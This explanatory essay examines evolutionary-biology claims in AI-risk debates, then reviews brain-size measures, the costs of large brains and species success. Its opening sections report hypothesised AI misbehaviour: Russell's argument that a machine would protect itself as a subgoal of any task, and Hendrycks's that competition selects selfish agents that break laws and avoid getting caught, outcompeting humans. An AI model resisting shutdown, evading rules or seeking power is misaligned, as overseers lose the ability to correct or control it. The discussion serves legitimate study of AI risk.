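# What evolutionary biology says about intelligence, dominance and displacement

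## The evolutionary claims made in arguments about AI risk

Evolutionary biology studies how populations of living things change over generations, and how species arise, spread and die out. Both sides of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity often borrow from it. Those who fear AI tend to point to what humans have done to other animals. Their opponents answer that animals, unlike computers, have a long history of struggle.

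Four claims account for much of what arguments about AI risk borrow from evolutionary biology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares humanity's future alongside smarter machines to the gorillas' present situation alongside humans. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, hold that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the least and most intelligent humans are close together on an absolute scale of intelligence. All four claims rely on ideas that have fairly exact meanings in biology.

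### Basic terms

Natural selection is the process by which a trait becomes more common because its bearers leave more offspring. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates them so that they apply outside biology: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and different variants propagate at different rates. Suppose green and brown beetles live on brown soil, birds find the green ones more easily, and young beetles take their colour from their parents. Brown will spread without any intent on the beetles' part.

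Fitness measures this propagation. For an animal, it usually means the expected number of surviving offspring, relative to others in the same population and environment. A scrawny male expected to leave four surviving offspring is therefore fitter than a strong, healthy one expected to leave two.

The Price equation puts the process into mathematics, and it contains no reference to genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

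Here z is an individual's value for some trait, w is its fitness, Δz is the average difference in the trait between its offspring and itself, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. It is zero if everyone has the same trait value or leaves the same number of offspring. The expectation term accounts for imperfect inheritance, and it cancels the effect of selection if offspring do not resemble their parents at all. Together, the two terms cover Lewontin's three conditions of variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance.

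Biologists most often define a species as a set of populations whose members can breed with one another in nature and do not normally breed with outsiders. This definition doesn't always draw a clear line, because closely related species sometimes interbreed. A species' niche is the range of conditions and resources in which it can maintain its population, including the temperatures it tolerates, what it eats and where it nests. The niches of gorillas and chimpanzees, for example, partly overlap. The two share some forests in central Africa and both eat fruit there, but when fruit is scarce, the gorillas turn to leaves and stems while the chimpanzees keep searching for fruit.

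Life history is a species' schedule of gestation, weaning, maturity, litter size and lifespan. A house mouse can breed at about six weeks old and bears about six young three weeks or so after mating. A female gorilla first gives birth at about ten years old, then has a single infant about every four years. A population that breeds as slowly as gorillas do recovers slowly from any loss, however intelligent its members are.

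### The gorilla problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans with gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014), before the comparison had a name. He wrote that humans owe their dominant position to the distinctive abilities of their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He added that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence.

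In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) called the difficulty of making something smarter than one's own species "the gorilla problem". He imagined gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors had been wise to give rise to humans, and concluding that it was a terrible idea. *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, describes the ancestry more accurately. About seven million years ago, the descendants of a now-extinct primate split into one branch leading to gorillas and another leading to humans. The textbook says that gorillas today have "essentially no control over their future", and that if success in AI would put people in that position, then perhaps they should stop working on it and give up the benefits.

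Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others", a definition that includes neither aggression nor a wish to rule.

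The analogy is only part of Russell's case. In the talk, he treats it as the source of a queasy feeling and then asks what exactly would go wrong. His answer, which comes from engineering, is that people give a machine a fixed objective but specify it badly, and the machine pursues it anyway. The evolutionary part of the argument is the syllogism's first premise, that humans hold power over other species because of their intelligence.

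That premise also does not require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell responds to the technology writer Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but that they still survive only because humans allow it.

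### The urge to dominate

Zador and LeCun set out the best-known reply in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). People who expect a machine takeover, they write, "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal. In living things, natural selection did that by building instincts to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Among the ancestors of humans, who were often violent primates, cleverness helped individuals win rank, which helped them reproduce. Humans therefore assume that intelligence and the pursuit of rank must go together. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence does not in itself create an urge to dominate, any more than having horns does.

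Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Their evidence from animals comes mainly from elephants and orangutans, which are intelligent but whose females do not seem to seek rank. They expect people to use AI as a weapon and expect it to disrupt work, but they reject the idea that a machine would decide on its own to take over.

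LeCun had made the point before, and so had the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that people project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Russell answers both by arguing that a machine needs no instinct for self-preservation, because it will arrive at self-preservation as a subgoal of almost any task. In the TED talk, he gave the example of a robot sent for coffee, which would have a reason to protect itself because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

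### Two meanings of dominance

Part of this quarrel comes from the word "dominance", which biologists use for two different things.

Social dominance is an individual's priority over others in its group, won by fighting, threat or deference. For example, gorillas give way to the silverback, the adult male at the head of their group. Observers identify who is dominant in this sense by watching which animals yield to which. The relation holds between individuals who meet, nearly always of the same species, and it makes sense to ask whether an animal is motivated to seek dominance.

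Ecological dominance belongs to a whole species. A species has it when it takes a large share of the resources or space in a place, or strongly influences the other species there. Beech trees, which have no desires, dominate a beech wood by taking most of the light. Farmers who clear a forest where gorillas live increase human ecological dominance without seeking social rank over the gorillas. A silverback is socially dominant, but his species has very little ecological dominance.

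Russell's gorilla problem and Bostrom's phrase about humanity's dominant position both concern ecological dominance. Zador and LeCun also start with ecological dominance, in the fear that machines might replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. But their explanation of where the drive to dominate comes from concerns social dominance, as do their examples of elephants and orangutans competing, or not competing, for rank and mates. Their argument answers Russell's only if a species, or a kind of machine, gains ecological dominance because its members have an urge to dominate. Russell's argument assumes that humans gained their ecological dominance through intelligence and not through something else they also had. Biological evidence can bear on both assumptions.

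### Natural selection among AIs

Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems lack the traits that natural selection produces because they have no evolutionary history. Hendrycks agrees with them about what natural selection produces, but he expects AI systems to undergo it from now on.

He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents (systems that act with some independence toward goals) will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, since males that kill cubs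 would leave more offspring.

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between states would subject AIs to natural selection. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options and will sometimes do better. Other companies then copy it. He thinks this process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Agents vary because different users want different things from them. Successive versions resemble each other because developers reuse code, data and designs, or because agents imitate earlier agents. And some versions spread while others fall out of use, much as Chrome displaced Internet Explorer. He counts a customer's choice between products as part of the selection. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them, though he allows that worldwide coordination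 could limit the competition.

Evolution depends on the number of generations, so AI could evolve very quickly. Hendrycks suggests that several generations of AI might pass within minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

The title of his paper makes a separate claim, which compares AIs with humans instead of with one another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the earlier paper, says that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans" and supports this with a list of advantages. Microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so on the lower figure a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second of human time. An AI can copy itself exactly, whereas producing a working adult takes people nine months and then about 20 years of upbringing. Hendrycks reads the automation of human jobs as a sign that this selection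 of AIs over humans has already begun. He also makes the gorilla comparison, arguing that tigers and gorillas are stronger than people but depend entirely on them for survival.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a diagram from his lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI able to improve AI would quickly surpass human ability. The diagram shows intelligence as a long line, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein almost touch, and the line continues well to the right of them. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the scale that everyday experience suggests, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

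His main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them minor "engine tweaks". Both men's brains differ far more in design from a chimpanzee's. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He also thinks intelligence could go far beyond the human level, because evolution did not shape human brains for science. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in the head takes a person's full concentration and trillions of synapses firing.

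People have disagreed with the scale from the start. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributes the difference to culture and to his own early reading of science fiction about planet-sized minds, though he concedes that fiction is not evidence.

Distances in the diagram represent differences in design. A scale of performance, in chess or physics for example, might space the same four figures differently. Russell doubts that any single scale can rank AI systems, since a search engine has a good memory but cannot plan, while the reverse is true of a chess program. But if Yudkowsky's spacing is right, a machine that moves steadily along the line will spend very little time between the village idiot and Einstein.

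### What counts as a species' success

Hendrycks writes that intelligence made humans "one of the most successful species on the planet". To test a claim like this, biologists have to choose a measure of success, and there are at least four: how many individuals are alive (abundance), how much of the planet they occupy (range), how long the species or its lineage lasts (persistence), and how many new species descend from it.

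Measures of evolutionary success often disagree. North America's passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the nineteenth century, but the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The peregrine falcon breeds on every continent except Antarctica but is sparse over most of that range. The tuatara, a reptile that lives wild only in New Zealand, is the last survivor of a lineage that split from the ancestors of lizards and snakes roughly 250 million years ago, so it ranks very high on persistence and very low on the other measures. A single kind of finch reached Hawaii several million years ago and gave rise to more than fifty species of honeycreeper within that small chain of islands, but most of them are now extinct.

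Humans do extremely well on abundance and range, with some eight billion people spread across every continent. *Homo sapiens* has persisted for only about 300,000 years so far, whereas mammal species commonly last a million years or more, and no other species has descended from ours. None of the four measures is the same as power in Russell's sense, or as ecological dominance. Chickens, for example, outnumber people by about three to one, but they have even less control over their future than gorillas do.

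### Comparing species fairly

One way to test claims about intelligence and success is to compare many species and see whether, for instance, those with larger brains live longer. But related species are not independent data points, because they inherited many of their traits from the same ancestors. If we plot ten monkey species and ten mouse species, brain size will correlate strongly with lifespan, because the monkeys have larger brains and live longer. Yet that correlation may reflect a single event, if one ancestral monkey acquired both traits and passed them to all ten descendants. The sample would then contain closer to one independent comparison than to twenty.

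The statistical remedy is phylogenetic correction, which requires a family tree of the species (a phylogeny). Joseph Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts, published in 1985, replaces the raw values with differences between neighbouring branches of the tree. It tests whether, of two sister species, the one with the larger brain also lives longer, and then makes the same comparison between pairs of reconstructed ancestors deeper in the tree. Each difference arose after its two branches split, so each can count as separate evidence. A later family of methods keeps the ordinary regression line but assumes that the more ancestry two species share, the more similar their deviations from the line will be. Correction can shrink or eliminate a correlation found in the raw species values, and occasionally it strengthens one. The result depends on having the right tree and a reasonable model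 of how traits change along its branches, so two careful teams can correct the same data and disagree.

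## What brain size measures and what a large brain costs

To relate intelligence to success across species, biologists need a measure of intelligence, and they usually use brain size as a substitute. They can weigh a brain or measure the inside of a skull in thousands of species, including extinct ones, but the largest experiments to give different species the same cognitive test have covered only a few dozen. Whether brain size rises and falls with intelligence depends on which species we compare and how we adjust for body size.

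### Scaling and the encephalization quotient

Larger animals have larger brains, partly because a larger body takes more nervous tissue to run. Among primates, body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size, according to the paper *Whatever you want*. Dividing brain mass by body mass doesn't remove the effect, because across species brain mass rises less than proportionally with body mass, which gives small animals high ratios. A shrew's brain makes up about 10% of its body mass, as *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* notes, and a human's about 2%.

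For the past century, biologists have described the relation with a power law, in which brain mass equals a constant times body mass raised to some exponent. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. Theorists have argued for an exponent of about 2/3 if brain mass follows the body's surface area, and 3/4 if it follows the energy the brain uses. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison used 2/3 in his encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass predicted from its body mass:

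EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The exponent means that an animal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain about 4.6 times as heavy. The constant 0.12 sets the scale so that a typical mammal scores about 1.

For a person who weighs 65 kg, 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives a predicted brain mass of 194 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 g, so the EQ is 1,350/194, or about 7. If the same person put on 15 kg, their EQ would fall to about 6, though their brain would be the same. With round figures for three other species, the formula gives:

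| Species | Body mass | Brain mass | Predicted brain mass | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Capuchin monkey | 3 kg | 70 g | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 120 kg | 490 g | 292 g | 1.7 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 3,509 g | 1.3 |

EQ is popular largely because it ranks humans far above every other species. But it also ranks the capuchin, a small South American monkey, well above the gorilla. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that cognitive tests rank the gorilla above the capuchin.

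EQ has another problem, which is that the line it relies on isn't straight. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammal species and found that the relation bends even on logarithmic axes. They added a squared term to the usual equation:

log(brain) = a + b·log(body) + c·(log(body))²

In mammals, c is about −0.019, so the slope becomes shallower as animals get heavier. On the logarithmic scale, it is about 44% lower in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order (a large group such as the primates or the rodents). Orders of large animals have shallower lines because they fall on the flatter part of the curve. Biologists had taken the different slopes as a sign that different orders follow different rules. Nobody yet knows why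 the curve bends. Venditti and colleagues tested the efficiency of the brain's wiring and the animals' metabolic rate as explanations, but neither accounted for the curvature.

Because of the bend, a straight-line fit makes very large animals look less brainy than they are. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found much the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. In their example of the sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg, while the actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg. Dividing actual by predicted mass, as EQ does, gives 0.65 on the straight line and 1.1 on the curve, which moves the whale from well below average for its size to slightly above. Venditti and colleagues conclude that biologists need to recheck earlier findings about which behaviours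 and life histories correlate with relative brain size. Humans remain exceptional on the curve, since relative brain mass changed about 23 times as fast on the branch leading to them as it typically did in mammals.

### Brain measures and cognitive tests

Researchers need test results from many species to find out which brain measure correlates best with intelligence. Deaner and colleagues (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, pooled published experiments on primates and sorted them into nine kinds of test. Great apes outperformed the other lineages. Some genera (groups of closely related species) did better than others overall, but no genus stood out on one particular kind of test. This suggests that primates differ in some general ability.

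A year later, Robert Deaner, Karin Isler, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik compared those overall scores with various brain measures in *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability*. Total brain size predicted the scores well, but measures that control for body size did not. The total size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which people often think of as its thinking part, predicted the scores no better than total brain size did.

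Deaner said in a press release from Grand Valley State University that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary. Without one, men would be expected to have higher IQs than women because their brains are larger, but there is no consistent difference. Elephants and whales would also be expected to be cleverer than people. He also said that the team had too few species to settle the question.

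In *A farewell to EQ*, van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021) estimated how much to correct brain size for body size. They assumed that males and females of the same species are about equally intelligent, so any extra brain in the larger sex is what the larger body requires. In primates whose males greatly outweigh the females, this gave an exponent of about 0.27, much lower than Jerison's 2/3. A gorilla weighs about 40 times as much as a capuchin. Scaling the capuchin's 70 g brain to a gorilla's body gives about 820 g with Jerison's exponent and about 190 g with the lower one. The gorilla's brain weighs 490 g, which looks small by Jerison's exponent but is more than twice what the lower one predicts. The new measure matched the results of cognitive tests better than EQ, and they advised researchers to stop using EQ.

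All of the evidence above comes from primates. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, including birds, rodents, carnivores and elephants. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another and had to search in the new place. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

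The result is weaker than it looks, because monkeys and apes account for most of it. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, notes that MacLean's team found a clear correlation between brain size and performance in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), but none in the other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B task. That comparison is weaker evidence because it included only three bird species, and an animal could fail the task simply because it is bad at following a human hand.

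Small-brained animals have since done very well on the cylinder task. Ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows matched great apes. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) report in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* that great tits, whose brains are 0.1% the volume of a chimpanzee's, succeeded on 80% of trials, close to the scores of crows and apes. Guppies, small tropical fish whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's sample, also performed like mammals and birds (*Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*).

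The cylinder task is probably too easy to reveal the difference in intelligence between a great tit and a chimpanzee. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which is all the cylinder requires, from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is among the most demanding forms of self-control. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment on 39 carnivore species in which a different measure, relative brain size, predicted which species solved a problem. The review calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

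### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons, the cells that process information, instead of weighing the brain. Her method dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that come from neurons and counts them in small samples. By this count, the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex.

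Brains of similar mass can have very different numbers of neurons. A capybara's brain weighs about 75 g and has about 1.6 billion neurons, while a macaque monkey's weighs about 87 g and has about 6.4 billion. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, whereas the density of neurons in primate brains is nearly the same in large brains as in small ones. Bird brains are even more densely packed. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g, but the region that corresponds to the cortex has over a billion neurons, about as many as a capuchin's cortex. This helps to explain why crows are so intelligent for their brain size.

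The elephant is a hard case for every measure of brain size. Its brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, more than three times as much as a human's, so absolute brain size ranks it too high, well above humans. EQ ranks it too low, with a score of 1.3, about the same as a camel's or a squirrel's, even though elephants use tools and keep track of dozens of companions. Using the primate exponent of 0.27 also ranks it too high, putting a five-tonne elephant slightly ahead of humans.

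Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of one African elephant in *The elephant brain in numbers*. They found about 257 billion, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Many of these neurons may help control the trunk. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel therefore argues that humans owe their cognitive abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex.

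That explanation fits the elephant, but researchers arrived at it partly by looking for a measure on which humans come first, as they did with EQ. It may also fail for some whales. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted cells in thin slices of tissue and estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Other researchers, using Herculano-Houzel's method, expect far fewer in whales. If the higher figure is right, the number of cortical neurons does not by itself explain human abilities, and how the neurons connect, or what a species can learn from its elders, must matter too.

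### Energy and reproduction

A large brain uses a lot of energy. An adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but consumes nearly 20% of its energy intake, according to Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. Gram for gram, the brain uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. It still uses most of this energy during sleep, so an animal cannot save much by thinking less when food is short.

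Growing the brain also takes a lot of energy, and in mammals the mother supplies much of it, through the placenta and then through her milk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied the consequences in 474 mammal species. They separated the effects of brain size from those of body size using phylogenetic path analysis, which tests networks of cause and effect among traits while allowing for shared ancestry. Species with larger brains for their body size had longer gestation, later weaning and smaller litters. All three slow reproduction, and they made the species more vulnerable to extinction.

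Marsupials show a trade-off between brain size and reproduction. In *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations*, Todorov, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) studied 176 species, about half of all living marsupials. Species with larger litters had smaller brains for their body size, though the effect was modest. The study found no clear link between relative brain size and diet, home range, group living, mating system, play or several other traits that biologists have proposed as reasons for large brains. Marsupials are a useful test because they all give birth after only 12 to 30 days of gestation, and their brains grow almost entirely after birth. Placental mammals, such as primates and rodents, vary far more in how they reproduce. Todorov and colleagues suspect that this variation produces some of the links other researchers have found between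 large brains and complex behaviour.

These costs may be why mammals have not all become brainier. Venditti and colleagues found a trend towards larger relative brain size only in primates, carnivores and rodents. Biologists have long suspected a general trend across mammals, known as the Marsh–Lartet rule. The trend was strongest in primates, whose brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of their family tree and body mass along fewer than 65%. In bats, relative brain size has changed unusually slowly, perhaps because a flying animal has to stay light.

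### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot show whether the brain itself causes the benefits and drawbacks, since species differ in many other ways. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) therefore bred guppies for brain size, in *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy*. They started with descendants of more than 500 wild fish from a river in Trinidad and set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs each. Because they had to remove a guppy's brain to weigh it, they let each pair produce at least two broods and then killed and dissected the parents. They calculated how far each parent's brain mass was above or below the value expected for its body length, and added the two figures for each pair. The offspring of the top 20% of pairs founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the bottom 20% founded a small-brained one. After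 two generations of selection, the lines differed by about 9% in relative brain size but not in body size.

The team then gave the fish a learning test in which they had to distinguish two symbols from four to find food. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females. Males showed no such difference, but male guppies are hard to motivate with food. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) instead used a female at the end of a maze as the reward, and large-brained males learned the route faster than small-brained ones.

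The large-brained guppy lines also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. The smaller guts fit the "expensive tissue" hypothesis of the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, who proposed that human ancestors could fuel a larger brain because their guts, which also use a lot of energy, became smaller. But Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

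The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the larger brains explained the better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, researchers tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded option kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how the fish learned it. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some kinds of learning and make little difference to others.

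Better learning is an advantage in evolution only if it helps the fish to survive or reproduce. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies, divided evenly by sex and brain size, in each of six artificial streams with shallow refuges. After six weeks, they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained females. Among males, brain size made no clear difference, with 38% of the large-brained and 40% of the small-brained surviving. The team suggests that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are also more colourful, and so easier for predators to see.

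Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept both lines in benign conditions without predators and found that large-brained guppies of both sexes had 22% shorter lifespans. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. For a female, a larger brain is an advantage if predators are common enough for better survival to outweigh the smaller broods, but a disadvantage in a tank without predators. The experiments do not show whether the benefit outweighs the loss in a Trinidadian river, because nobody has measured lifetime reproduction there.

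### Brain size as a stand-in for intelligence

Among primates, total brain size is a reasonable rough guide to cognitive ability. It ranks apes above monkeys, as cognitive tests do, and a modest correction for body size probably improves it. It is much less useful for small differences, and even among humans it is only weakly related to test scores. Between distant groups, such as birds and elephants, brain mass is a poor guide, because a gram of brain can contain very different numbers of neurons with very different functions, some of which have little to do with intelligence. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, mention fish that sense electric fields and primates with precise control of their hands as cases where senses and movement alone might account for a larger brain.

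Studies of which species survive, spread or die out mostly use brain size relative to body size, because they compare animals as different as mice and elephants. In primates, at least, relative brain size predicts cognition less well than total brain size. Species with relatively large brains also tend to reproduce slowly, which itself affects survival. So if large-brained species fare better or worse than others, their intelligence is only one possible reason.

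## Whether large-brained species survive longer and spread further

Large brains have evolved many times, even though they slow reproduction and use a lot of energy. The leading explanation is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain helps an animal invent new behaviour when its surroundings change. A mammal that can switch to unfamiliar food, or learn to avoid a new predator, is less likely to die early, and the extra breeding years can make up for starting to breed late. If the hypothesis is right, large-brained species should cope better than others with new places and changing conditions.

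*Large-brained mammals live longer* (González-Lagos, Sol and Reader, 2010) tested the link between brain size and lifespan in 493 mammal species. Species with larger brains for their body size had longer maximum recorded lifespans and more years to breed. Both results held after accounting for shared ancestry, diet, habitat, metabolic rate and the amount of research on each species, since more research turns up older individuals. But some of the record ages come from captive animals, which don't have to outwit predators or find their own food, so their long lives may reflect slow ageing rather than intelligence.

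A species can also do badly even when its members live long. African savanna elephants can live for more than 60 years, but they are endangered. To find out whether large brains help whole species, biologists have looked at how abundant large-brained species are, how well they spread and how often they die out.

### Abundance

Biologists often compare abundance by biomass, the combined mass of all living members of a group, because counting individuals would make almost any insect look more successful than a whale. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates biomass for all the major groups of living things, measured as carbon, which makes up about 15% of an animal's living weight. All animals together contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

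| Group | Biomass (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| Marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans | 1 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (a single species) | 0.05 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Humans make up about 3% of animal biomass, which is extraordinary for one species, but Antarctic krill, shrimp-like crustaceans a few centimetres long, come close. Mammals and birds generally have much larger brains for their size than other animals, yet all wild mammals and birds together have less than a fifth of the biomass of termites. Livestock outweigh people, but only because people breed and feed them. Cattle and pigs, which make up most livestock biomass, have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

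*The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), a later census by researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science, used living weight instead of carbon. It estimated livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, wild marine mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at only about 20 million. The white-tailed deer, the wild boar and the African elephant are among the largest contributors to the wild land mammal total, and only the elephant is famous for its intelligence. Fewer than a million great apes live in the wild.

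Humans have also become this abundant only recently. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and domestic mammals combined. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have lost more than half their biomass. Human brains have not grown since 1850, so brain size alone cannot explain the change.

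Past biomass is less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals had about seven times their present biomass before the extinctions of the last ice age. But *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the figure comes from a single 2008 estimate, and that many people who cite it ignore its uncertainty.

Wild land mammals with larger brains tend to live at lower population densities. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* describes an analysis that found this pattern across hundreds of species, including mice, monkeys, kangaroos and foxes. A likely reason is that each large-brained animal needs more food, so the same land supports fewer of them. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, whose study of 474 mammals linked large brains to slow reproduction, found signs of the same pattern, mainly in carnivores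 and primates.

### Spread

People have carried thousands of animal populations to new places for hunting, for farming, as pets or by accident. Some established themselves and others died out. These introductions are a useful test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis because all the animals faced an unfamiliar environment and historical records often include the failures.

The ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 introductions of birds in 2005 and more than 400 introductions of mammals in 2008. In both groups, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The mammal result held after the team allowed for how much effort people put into each introduction and how many habitats the species used, both of which also affect success. This is only a tendency, and the house mouse is an exception. Its encephalization quotient is about 0.5,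 half that of a typical mammal, but it has spread to every continent except Antarctica.

Sol's team also had evidence that behaviour linked brain size to colonising success in birds. Ornithologists often publish short notes when they see a wild bird feeding in a new way, and the biologist Louis Lefebvre and colleagues used these notes to measure how inventive different birds are. They found more reports of innovation in orders of birds whose forebrains are large for their body size, according to the review *Behavioral flexibility*. Sol's team found that the more inventive species were also the better colonists.

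Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found the same tendency in amphibians and reptiles. It held in six of the seven regions of the world they compared, but in Australasia the species with smaller brains did better. They suggest that food is scarcer there, which would make a large brain harder to maintain. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* reports that relative brain size did not predict which parrot species established breeding populations in the United States (p = 0.341), but the time since their first introduction did (p = 0.002). However, nearly all parrots have large brains, so comparing them with one another is a weak test.

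Introduced animals also skip the hardest part of spreading, because people transport them. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* examined birds that reached remote islands by themselves. Families with larger brains were no more likely to include island species. Common colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, mostly because their brains grew larger after they colonized the islands. A biologist who looked only at living island birds could therefore wrongly conclude that larger brains had helped their ancestors get there.

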